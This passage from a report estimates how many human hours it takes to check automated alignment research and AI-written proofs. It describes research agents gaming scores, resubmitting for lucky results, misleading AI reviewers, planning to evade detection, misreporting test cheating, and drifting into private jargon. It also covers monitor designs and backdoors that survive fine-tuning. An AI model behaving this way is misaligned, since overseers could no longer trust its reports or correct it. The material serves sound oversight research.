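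For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve the score on every benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

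| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
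| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group influence the text | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Deception | Saying something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |

Anthropic also compared the agents with six experienced safety researchers. Over several runs on deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while the researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing how it scored. The agents' average includes only the winner of each run, while the human average includes every idea. In their full report, Chen and colleagues show that the best human idea that preserved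 the model's general abilities closed 51%. They add that picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result, and they do not treat the comparison between agents and people as direct.

People checked the human proposals much more closely than the agents' methods. A second expert reviewed every human proposal before it was accepted. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them, according to Chen and colleagues. Two AI reviewers therefore examined each method before training began. One read the code to see whether the agent was using forbidden data or copying answers from a stronger model. The other compared the code with a short paper describing the method, which the agent had to write before it had any results and could not change later to fit them.

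### How well the tests held up

The methods generally worked beyond the benchmarks the agents had optimised them on. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. With these methods, the model also did better than the original in almost all audits with Petri, an automated tool that invents new situations and converses with the model.

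These results depended on what humans chose to measure. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. The agents had followed the rules, but optimising for one benchmark gave them no reason to look for a method that worked more widely.

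Chen and colleagues also had to anticipate methods that would make a model look safer without making it more useful. In a separate run on a model with 32 billion parameters, they rejected methods that made it refuse harmless requests more often. Of the agents' 340 scored submissions, 69 failed this check. These included the highest-scoring method, which scored 48 and would have appeared to be the best without the check. The best method that passed every check scored about 22.

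Chen and colleagues checked whether each method damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but the check was too weak to detect some likely damage. It generally rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, because the tests were too small to distinguish smaller drops from noise. The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, and by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them, yet Anthropic's summary says that the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The full report explains that passing the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that the model is unharmed.

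Higher scores may also stop being informative at some point. For deception, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four methods from different places in the ranking. The top method was no safer than one from the middle, scoring 5.7 against 5.4 on a ten-point scale where lower is better. The result for prompt injection was similar, at 2.1 against 2.5. This is too little evidence for a general rule, and they present it as an open question. If the pattern is general, a reviewer would gain little by studying only the method with the highest score.

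Chen and colleagues did not publish the hours they spent on the tests, but they describe enough of the work for a rough estimate. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were right, that the benchmark provoked the behaviour, that it differed from the others and that it ran quickly enough. With three to five benchmarks for each failure and another that the agents never saw, they would have inspected 40 to 60. At two minutes per example or response, this would take 67 to 100 hours, or roughly three minutes for each of the 1,601 methods. The estimate excludes the time spent on rejected benchmarks, on choosing the checks and on building the system.

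### Sixty hours on a production-grade model

Chen and colleagues also tried a case closer to what a leading developer might do with its next model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 agents an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents could create training data but could not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours they tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

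The 60 hours cover only the search, and no figure has been published for how long people spent preparing it or checking the result. The result also needs more checking than the main experiment's did. Petri was an independent test in the main experiment, where the agents optimised for other benchmarks, but here they optimised for the Petri score itself, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere. Chen and colleagues measured only ten failures and did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A developer would want evidence on both points before replacing its usual alignment training with 2,400 examples.

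### The cost of reading every transcript

After the main experiment, an AI monitor read the transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, to look for cheating. Because the transcripts were too long for a model to read at once, the monitor divided each one into pieces, rated each piece from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and summarised the pieces in stages. A rating of 4 or 5 for any piece flagged the whole transcript. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged transcript in full to decide whether the agent had cheated. This left 39 cases out of 1,601, the 2.4% that Anthropic excluded.

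Having people read all 1,601 transcripts would have been expensive. Anthropic paid the researchers who wrote the human proposals $150 an hour, which is a reasonable price for a qualified reader. The reading time is harder to estimate, because the lengths of the transcripts are unpublished. If all the agents had used their full 48 hours, they would have worked for 2,400 hours in total, an average of one and a half hours per method. The table gives the cost of reading every transcript under three assumptions.

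| Assumed minutes per transcript | Reviewer-hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Time for ten reviewers at 30 hours a week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 270 | about $40,000 | about 1 week |
| 30 | about 800 | about $120,000 | under 3 weeks |
| 120 | about 3,200 | about $480,000 | almost 11 weeks |

In ten minutes, a reviewer could skim the agent's reasoning and look for open admissions of cheating. Thirty minutes is probably enough to follow the main decisions and look at suspicious parts of the code. Confirming that the code did what the agent claimed might take two hours or more.

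Reading the transcripts at 30 minutes each would have taken 800 hours and cost $120,000. That is at least twelve times the cost of running the agents, which was about $4 an hour, or at most $9,600 in total, excluding graphics processors. A leading developer could easily afford $120,000, but 800 hours from qualified reviewers may be difficult to find. If the ten searches ran at the same time, the agents would finish in two days, while ten reviewers would need almost three weeks to read the transcripts. Reading only the 39 flagged transcripts, at two hours each, would take 78 hours.

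### What the monitor's figures leave unknown

In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its proposals. Some cases fall into more than one group. Chen and colleagues do not estimate how many cases the monitor missed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. Several agents did write down how they planned to avoid detection, which made them easy to catch. An agent that cheated without writing about it would be harder to find, so there may be cases beyond the 39.

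The reviewer that confirmed the flags was also the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8. If the model does not recognise something as cheating when it does the research, it may not recognise it when it reads the transcript. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* worries more generally that copies of one model doing research may all make the same mistakes, whereas scientists correct one another partly because they make different ones. Li and colleagues also tested agents on finding hacks in automated research, and concluded that current agents cannot locate them well enough. The section on using AI to do the checking discusses how far developers can rely on AI reviewers.

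The monitor worked from a list of known ways to cheat, with an extra category for anything else. In April, however, the researchers had not predicted any of the hacks that their agents used. Some problems may also not count as cheating. Resubmitting the same model until it gets a lucky score breaks the rules, but an agent that submits 150 slightly different methods also gets many chances at a lucky score. A commenter on *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about Arcadia Impact's attempts to read its own runs, calls the practice "lottery-farming" and has seen it in unrelated projects.

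The 2.4% figure also doesn't measure how many of the other 1,562 methods were sound. An honest agent can misread an experiment, write a faulty program or find a method that works on only one model, and the monitor wasn't looking for these mistakes. The acceptance rate in the throughput model depends on all of them, so a developer could not assume that 97.6% of the agents' work was ready to use.

Reviewers could estimate how much cheating was missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Reading 100 of them for 30 minutes each would take 50 hours and cost $7,500. If the reviewers found no cheating, and could be relied on to notice it, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unflagged transcripts, at most 47, contained any. They could also spend two hours on each of the ten winning methods, which would take another 20 hours. But agents often built on one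 another's code, so to trust a winning method, a reviewer might also have to read the transcripts of several earlier ones.

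## Arcadia Impact's attempts to read its own automated research runs

Researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, tried to read the records of their own automated research and described three runs in August 2026. They found the records hard to follow, and their first impression of a run was sometimes wrong even when they knew the task well.

*Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes a team of eight in London that works closely with the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and receives funding from it. One of the London team's three main projects is building systems for automated alignment research.

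In a typical run, four to six Claude agents work on the same task for about 16 hours. They submit a couple of hundred "findings", each with a hypothesis and a result. The agents can run a public test themselves, but a hidden metric scores every submission, and the scores appear on a leaderboard. Agents can also read and comment on each other's submissions.

### Fifty hours to read sixteen hours of work

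Arcadia did not publish how long its researchers spent reading the submissions. If a reviewer took 15 minutes on each, enough to read the hypothesis and the result and look through the code but not to rerun anything, 200 submissions would take 50 reviewer-hours, about three times the length of the run. Even at five minutes each, they would take nearly 17 hours, slightly longer than the run.

If the team started a new run every weekday, spending 15 minutes reading each submission would take 250 hours a week. Eight people who each spent 30 hours a week on review, and did no other research, would have only 240 hours.

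### Teaching a model synthetic concepts

The simplest of the three tasks was to teach a model bundles of invented associations without making it less coherent. One bundle might link the colour red, dogs and triangles. A model that had learned the bundle could fill in the missing items when given only some of them. The score was the model's accuracy at this on held-out data, provided the model stayed above a minimum level of coherence.

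The researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well and all the agents had stayed focused and submitted valuable work. The scores rose in steady steps throughout, which gave the same impression. Arcadia then questioned copies of the agents about their goals and looked more closely at the points where the answers were worrying. One agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had dismissed the public test as uninformative and begun optimising directly for the hidden score. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made at least ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky score.

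Copying a competitor may have been harmless, since the agents were allowed to read one another's work. Repeated submissions are a bigger problem because, as Chen and colleagues noted of their own agents, the best of many noisy scores is inflated. Suppose ten methods are equally good, but their scores include normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, and a chart of the best score so far would show progress even though no method was better than the others.

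Arcadia Impact thinks the cheating was minor and did not reduce the overall quality of the run. The researcher may therefore have been right about the results but wrong about how the agents behaved. The same lapse in attention could matter much more in a run where the cheating affected the conclusion.

### Backdoors that survive further training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Arcadia asked its agents to install one that would survive random fine-tuning (further training) without making the model less capable. The agents submitted trained models, and the scoring system fine-tuned each one in the same way, then tested whether the backdoor still worked and how capable the model was.

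This test was too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests and used them to improve their methods. Eventually they found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning does not remove. Arcadia judges the result correct and useful, and calls the run by far the most successful of the three. It attributes this success to the agents being unable to raise their score any further, which left them free to pursue what the researchers actually wanted.

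The researchers' first impression of this run was favourable and held up, though the agents' obscure writing made it hard to confirm. They were surprised that the agents had written their own tests, so they repeated the run with one fewer agent. The new agents also found the test too easy, built stronger attacks and tried similar strategies. This suggests that the behaviour was not due to chance, but it is weak evidence that the result is sound, because agents running the same model may repeat the same mistakes.

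Arcadia's agents did some of the test design that Wen and colleagues expect people to do, but people then had to check the tests as well as the results. A person had also chosen a precise goal at the start, which the undirected agent in Li and colleagues' experiment lacked.

### An essay with a set conclusion

The third task was much less clearly defined. Arcadia asked the agents to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting Claude's opinions about AI safety by talking to it. Anthropic's agents had worked towards benchmarks, but no benchmark exists for an essay like this, so AI judges scored it.

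Arcadia hoped that the agents would gradually add evidence and improve the argument. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed except in its wording and sentence order. The agents had noticed that the judges were inconsistent, giving the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. All of them ended up resubmitting the same text to get a higher score by chance.

The researchers tried to stop this in three ways:

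- They left comments asking the agents to try something new. The agents made a slightly larger change to the wording, saw no improvement in the score, and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed how the score was calculated. The agents worked out that half of it now came from an AI debater, and ran debates on their own models to study it. They concluded that this score was noisy too, and went back to resubmitting.
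- They supplied a version of the post that a researcher had been writing, for the agents to build on. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly, and went back to resubmitting.

The agents were originally instructed to maximise the score, and they put this ahead of later requests to do good research. Clearer instructions at the start might have helped. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an honest solution could not pass every test. Five of the seven models cheated in 65% or more of their attempts. When Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification, leave the faulty test failing and explain the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

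It may be harder to write such an instruction for research. One commenter on Arcadia's post had asked Claude to write a program that redraws images using polygons. Claude could see its score on one set of hidden images, but the commenter told it that its true goal was to do well on another set. Claude was to make 20 submissions, and the last 13 were the same algorithm with different random seeds. That could raise the score Claude saw but was a poor way to do well on the other set.

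Arcadia repeated the essay task with a different Claude model and a different number of agents. The run lasted 16 hours instead of 6, and nobody intervened. The agents again resubmitted the same text, and the researcher dismissed the whole run as worthless. But when the team questioned copies of the agents, it found periods of real work. One agent had restarted without its earlier conversation, stopped resubmitting rivals' posts, and begun collecting and analysing data from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI alignment. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it returned to chasing the score. Other agents had used outside AI models to test their claims.

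Arcadia's researchers missed misconduct in a run they thought had gone well and useful work in one they thought had failed. Three examples cannot show how often either mistake happens. The work they overlooked may not have been worth much, because the agents' main evidence in both essay runs was the share of changes to Inspect, a framework for testing AI systems, that Claude had written. This shows that Claude helped to write the software, but not that researchers had adopted its opinions. Arcadia Impact also acknowledges that deciding the essay's conclusion in advance may have encouraged the agents to misbehave, by suggesting that misrepresentation was acceptable.

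### Why the records are slow to read

The 50-hour estimate covers only the submissions, and the agents' full transcripts are probably much longer. Li and colleagues assembled 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. Each contained at least one instance of reward hacking, which they had planted in most cases. The median transcript was over a million characters long and contained 264 commands, typically only one of which was part of a hack. At six characters per word and 250 words per minute, a person would need almost 12 hours to read it. Five transcripts of that length would take about 60 hours, although a reader could skip some of the computer output. AI readers are much faster, but the best one that Li and colleagues tested found only 73% of the hacking commands on average, and about 30% of the commands it flagged were not part of a hack.

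Arcadia also reports that during every run, the agents' language drifts until outsiders cannot follow it. Late in the backdoor run, one agent wrote that its submission "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". This probably describes a sensible experiment that tested two ingredients separately and together to find out what one of them added. But a reviewer would have to search earlier submissions to learn what "keying" and "meta" meant.

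Agents can develop private language without trying to hide what they are doing. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated an imaginary alien. One agent could see the symptoms and the other had the instructions for treating them, so they had to communicate. When messages had to be very short and the agents could discuss their communication between rounds, they developed a shorthand that people could not understand. Without the discussions, no new language emerged. Arcadia's agents could also comment on one another's work, but Arcadia does not mention limiting message length, so their jargon may have had a different cause.

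In *SCARCE* (2026), groups of coding agents negotiated with one another for a long time, but the phrasing of their private reasoning hardly changed. The share of new words fell from about 50% to about 12%, so the agents increasingly reused the same vocabulary. An outsider might still not have understood it, since people can use the same jargon for years. Arcadia relied on its researchers' impressions of the drift in its own agents' language and did not measure it.

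Arcadia Impact suspects that a researcher who already has an idea of how a run went will ask an AI system to search the logs for what they expect to find. Someone who thinks a run succeeded may ask which methods worked best, but not whether any agent gamed the score. The AI system may correctly answer the question it was asked and still leave the researcher with a mistaken impression of the run. A second reader who had not seen the scores or heard the first reader's opinion might notice more, but this would take more reviewer-hours.

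Reviewers could save some time by having a program remove exact copies, which would have helped with the essay runs. Near-copies are harder to remove safely because a small change might be important. A reviewer who has just read 20 versions of the same post may also skim the next submission and miss that the agent has returned to real research. After reading every submission, reviewers still have to combine the findings into an overall conclusion, a step where Bowkis and colleagues expect further mistakes.

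### Questioning a copy of the agent

Arcadia's best tool so far is what it calls a check-in. Researchers copy an agent's conversation, either partway through a run or after it has finished, and question the copy. They ask what its current goal is and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. An AI judge then compares the agent's stated goal and its behaviour with what the researcher wanted, and gives a score from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome).

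The answers can be frank. In the synthetic concepts run, the agent that was making nearly identical submissions explained that the final ranking would use its best score, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

Check-ins could save a lot of reading time. If five agents each answered one every hour for 16 hours, a reviewer could read all 80 answers in 80 minutes, at a minute each, then spend a few more hours on the parts of the run where the scores had dropped.

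However, Arcadia warns against relying heavily on check-ins, because an agent can lie. In Ozer and Nti's main experiment, three models cheated. Their reasoning noted the conflict between the test and the specification in 95% of cheating episodes, but their final reports explained it clearly in only 27%. Some agents used euphemisms such as "compatibility value" for code they had written to pass the faulty test. Of two models added later, one never explained the conflict clearly and the other did so in 84% of its cheating episodes. Agents might be more candid if asked directly than they were in these end-of-task reports.

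Training can also make models more candid. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model trained to report separately on whether it had followed its instructions. The developers rewarded the report only for honesty, so the model lost nothing by admitting a violation. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Most of these failures occurred because the model was confused about the instructions or did not realise it had made a mistake. Arcadia's agents had no such training for their check-ins, and even with it they could not have confessed to errors in experiments they believed were sound.

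A commenter on Arcadia's post pointed out that asking agents how they would behave without a competition draws attention to the competition and may influence the answer. The commenter considered the hundreds of submissions better evidence, because they record what the agents did, and asked whether any agent had received a high check-in score while plainly chasing the leaderboard. Arcadia has not published a comparison of the check-in scores with the submissions. It found the misconduct in the synthetic concepts run by looking where the scores fell, so it could have missed misconduct in periods when an agent's scores stayed high. As with Anthropic's unflagged transcripts, reading a random sample from those periods would help show how much was missed.

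### Rebuilding a result from instructions

Another commenter suggested that the research agent submit written instructions instead of a finished solution. A separate agent would follow the instructions, and the scoring system would score what it built. The instructions would have to be clear enough for the second agent to succeed, so a person should be able to understand the main parts of the method by reading them.

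This would give agents a reason to write clearly throughout a run. Agents would also find it harder to win with a lucky version of a trained model, because the second agent would have to train a new one. An agent could still submit the same instructions many times, so the scoring system might need to average the results of several attempts to rebuild each method. That would use more computing power but little extra human time.

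Instructions that are clear to another AI agent may be unclear to a person. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that new agents could learn an existing private language by watching others use it, without being told what the terms meant. If the agent doing the rebuilding had read the earlier submissions, it might understand "keying" and "meta" when a human reviewer did not. Showing the agent only the instructions would be a better test of their clarity.

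The proposal suits the synthetic concepts and backdoor tasks, where a second agent can repeat the training and measure the outcome. It would be less useful for the essay, since another agent could follow the writing instructions exactly and still produce a bad argument.

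## AI-written proofs refereed by mathematicians

A mathematical proof should be easier to review than the record of an experiment, because all the evidence for the conclusion is on the page. A referee doesn't need to know how many ideas the author tried first. Carlsmith noted that mathematicians also have a good record of agreeing on which proofs are correct. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, brought experts together twice in 2026 to referee AI-written proofs. Its reports contain enough detail to estimate how long the refereeing took.

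### The second round of First Proof

The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. The organisers posted ten problems, gave anyone with an AI system a week to try them, and discussed the answers online. According to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, some answers were nearly impossible to vet. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models solved perhaps eight of the problems but also produced thousands of pages of "garbage".

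*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test, using ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but had not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls existing models many times and uses them to check and improve an answer. A technical fault prevented one system from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions.

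Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to referee the AI-written solutions. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The organisers then acted as editors and combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict for each solution.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Referees had only stylistic complaints | 5 |
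| Minor revisions | An expert could easily correct the errors or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Rejected | The strategy was not clearly salvageable | 19 |

If the first two verdicts count as passes, 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed. The rate varied widely between systems. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on 6 of its 9 solutions. Princeton's Momus, which had technical faults during its run, passed on 1 of 10.

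When referees disagreed, it was usually about how serious a flaw was. One of the two referees for problem 1 asked for minor revisions to ProofCouncil's answer, and the other considered it essentially flawless. The referees for problem 8 debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer or ask for major revisions. A key step relied on a "fact" that the answer wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought this claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

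A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to treat an error as minor if a competent mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. A solution that needed major revisions would require another review. Some answers fell close to the line between minor and major, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten.

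Abouzaid and colleagues do not estimate how many errors the referees missed. Having two or three referees helps, but they all had the same two-day deadline and could have missed the same mistake.

### Reviewer-hours per proof

If the referees worked eight hours a day, they spent 30 × 2 × 8 = 480 hours, or about 12 reviewer-hours on each of the 39 solutions. At six hours a day, they spent about 9. Two or three referees shared each solution, so each spent roughly three to six hours on it.

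Only 17 solutions passed, so reviewers spent about 28 hours per passing proof. If every solution took equally long to review, they spent about 18 hours per passing proof on ProofCouncil's solutions and over 120 on Momus's.

These estimates leave out much of the human work. Gilbert, who contributed a problem, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the contributors prepared around 20 questions. They also had to write solutions, which other experts refereed before the test. The referees at Harvard could compare the AI's answers with a human solution, and they only had to learn the background once because they read several attempts at the same problem. Someone refereeing a single AI proof of an open problem would have neither advantage.

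Contributors also estimated how long the proofs had taken them, or would take a specialist, so the checking ratio can be roughly calculated. Three referees spent two days on each problem, or 48 hours in total at eight hours a day. That comes to 12 hours per solution, or 16 for problem 6, which had only three solutions.

| Problem | Time for people to solve it | Hours, at 40 a week | Checking ratio |
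|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (combinatorial topology) | 3 to 4 hours | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | 2 weeks, at a third of working time | about 27 | about 0.45 |
| 10 (von Neumann algebras) | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 80 to 120 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| 5 (stochastic equations) | 4 to 5 weeks | 160 to 200 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| 6 (lattice theory) | 4 to 5 months | about 700 to 870 | about 0.02 |

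The table counts one person's time, but several of the problems had more than one author, so some of the true ratios are lower. The referees for problem 7 may also have finished early. Even so, the time saved clearly depends on how hard the proof was to find. At 28 reviewer-hours per passing proof, an expert who switched from proving results to reviewing AI proofs would save no time on results that take 28 hours to prove. On results like problem 5, the expert would get through six or seven times as many by reviewing as by proving.

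The proofs cost much less to produce than to review. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered all ten problems for $117, and the nine answers that the organisers timed averaged about 39 minutes each. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid its human researchers, 12 reviewer-hours would cost $1,800, about 150 times the cost of the average answer.

By October the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that 30 reviewers again met for two days, this time to grade five systems on ten problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, at a total cost of $36. The other three systems solved four, three and none, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). If every system answered every problem it did not decline, the reviewers had 45 solutions to grade, of which 23 were correct. If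 they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 11 reviewer-hours per solution, or 21 per correct solution. The fall from 28 hours per correct solution to 21 is only a rough guide, since *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the problems and scoring rules had both changed.

Under one rule change, a wrong answer scored less than no answer. Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five problems, which saved reviewers about 50 hours, based on the average review time per answer. A system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, made major errors in every answer it submitted. Reading ten such answers would have taken more than 100 hours.

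### Why the proofs were slow to read

Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that a main finding of the second round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Referees often found that the AI systems had explained routine steps in meticulous detail and difficult ones only briefly. A system might write that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", or cite a paper that did not contain the claim.

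Referees had to know the literature or look up the citations to catch these errors. In problem 3, two systems relied on lemmas that did not appear in the works they cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. In problem 5, ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but it held only "almost everywhere", meaning that it can fail on a set of measure zero. The rest of the proof depended on the difference, and Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake.

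Correct proofs could also be slow to read. Moskowitz reports that some took a mathematician hours to decipher. A referee who considered one answer to problem 6 essentially flawless still found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because the technical arguments were tangled together and the answer did not explain their purpose. None of the answers to the geometry problem included a diagram. In October, a third of ProofCouncil's answers still received negative scores for exposition, although nine out of ten were correct.

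Repairing a proof can take longer than reviewing it. One referee thought ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10 had the right approach but would take an expert between two days and a week to rewrite. That is 16 to 40 working hours, compared with about 12 for the review. The referees who debated the answer to problem 8 also spent a lot of time trying to fill its gap, so they were doing some of the research themselves.

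### Working hours and waiting time

Refereeing a typical mathematics proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American, while First Proof's referees took two days. Most of the half year passes while the editor looks for referees or before the referees get round to the paper, so the difference doesn't mean that First Proof's referees worked a hundred times as fast. If a journal's referees spent a total of 12 hours on a paper over 26 weeks, that would be about 1% of one person's working time.

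Finding referees has become harder. Achim cites data from a major journal submission system, where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. At 22%, an editor must send four or five invitations, on average, to find one referee. First Proof's organisers also needed several rounds of invitations, but they sent them before the AI systems had produced anything. The systems finished by 1 June, and the verdicts came out on 10 June.

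A developer could organise its reviewers this way and get verdicts within days, but each proof would still take as many reviewer-hours. Journal referees may need more than 12 hours, because many papers are much longer than First Proof's and referees have to judge importance as well as correctness.

OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time and that 42% came with a complete formal proof in Lean. Refereeing the 216 or so results without one, at 12 hours each, would take about 2,600 reviewer-hours, as much as five meetings like the one at Harvard. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

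Mathematicians also read proofs to learn from them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that people could do many new things with the ideas in these papers if they understood them. Understanding them would take more hours, even for results a computer has already checked.

### The minimum-spanning-tree paper

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm that finds one in linear time, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The problem had been open for decades. Aaronson's November post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those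 ideas.

The statement gives no hours for this work. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so unless the three had early access, they had at most about three weeks. If they all worked on it full time, that would be 360 hours, including time spent prompting the model and writing the paper, but the real figure could be far lower.

First Proof's referees only had to reach a verdict, while Khanna, Putterman and Song also made the proof easier for others to read. This can save time overall if the result has many readers. Suppose a team spends 100 hours simplifying a proof, and each later reader then needs 5 hours to check it instead of 12. After 15 readers, the simplification has saved more time than it took. Simplifying would be hard to justify for a minor lemma that only two people will read, but an important result in alignment might need checking by several developers, outside evaluators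 and a government.

### Twice as many papers at one conference

In November 2026, the public list of submissions to STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, showed 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

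The committee therefore adopted experimental rules. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

If each of 800 papers received three reviews of three hours, the time Leike assumed for NeurIPS, the reviews would take 7,200 hours. Spreading those hours over 1,665 papers would leave 4.3 hours per paper instead of 9. Giving each of the 1,665 papers the 12 hours that First Proof's referees had would take about 20,000 hours, which is ten people's full-time work for a year.

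The number doubled despite the limit of five papers, which only restricts the most prolific authors. The video may help more, because a reviewer can watch it in a few minutes and see whether the author seems to understand the paper. But an author could memorize a script written by AI, and someone who understands a proof may still have missed an error in it.

### How cheaper papers redirect reviewers' attention

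Achim's model of a journal helps to explain why reviewers might use their time less well as papers become easier to produce. The editor cannot observe quality, and decides in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope (roughly, how ambitious they are). A careful review rewards researchers, because they want reviewers to establish the value of their work.

An invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose an ambitious paper takes a strong researcher 10 weeks to write and a weak researcher 30, and each would work up to 20 weeks to get the careful review such a paper receives. Only the strong researcher writes one. If AI halves both times, the weak researcher needs 15 weeks and submits an ambitious paper too.

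The editor could demand papers of twice the scope, so that the weak researcher would again need 30 weeks, but reviewers would then have more to check. Alternatively, the editor could review ambitious papers less thoroughly, which would make them less worth imitating but leave strong work with too little scrutiny. Reviewing modest papers more carefully would also discourage imitation, but it would use reviewers' time on weaker work. Achim shows that even the best combination of these policies gives strong work less attention than it deserves and weak work more. As papers take less work to produce, separating strong work from weak takes more reviewer time, and the editor may eventually treat them alike.

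In the model, weaker papers also lead reviewers to offer less of their time. Lauren Williams, another of First Proof's organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". First Proof gave its referees modest research funding, but journals usually rely on goodwill.

Achim's model assumes that the editor cannot see quality. Without that assumption, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge. Some evidence suggests that the usual signs of quality are becoming less useful. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that more sophisticated writing went with a better chance of publication for human-written manuscripts but a worse chance for those written with AI help. The model doesn't predict when verified knowledge would start to fall in any real field, and the doubling of submissions to STOC doesn't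 show that it has.

Better early screening and tools that shorten reviews would help. Achim also finds that submission fees based on a paper's scope can discourage imitation. First Proof's penalty for wrong answers has a similar purpose, and a developer could score its own agents the same way. The agents would have to judge their own proofs well, or they might withhold sound ones and confidently submit unsound ones.

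### Proofs in alignment theory

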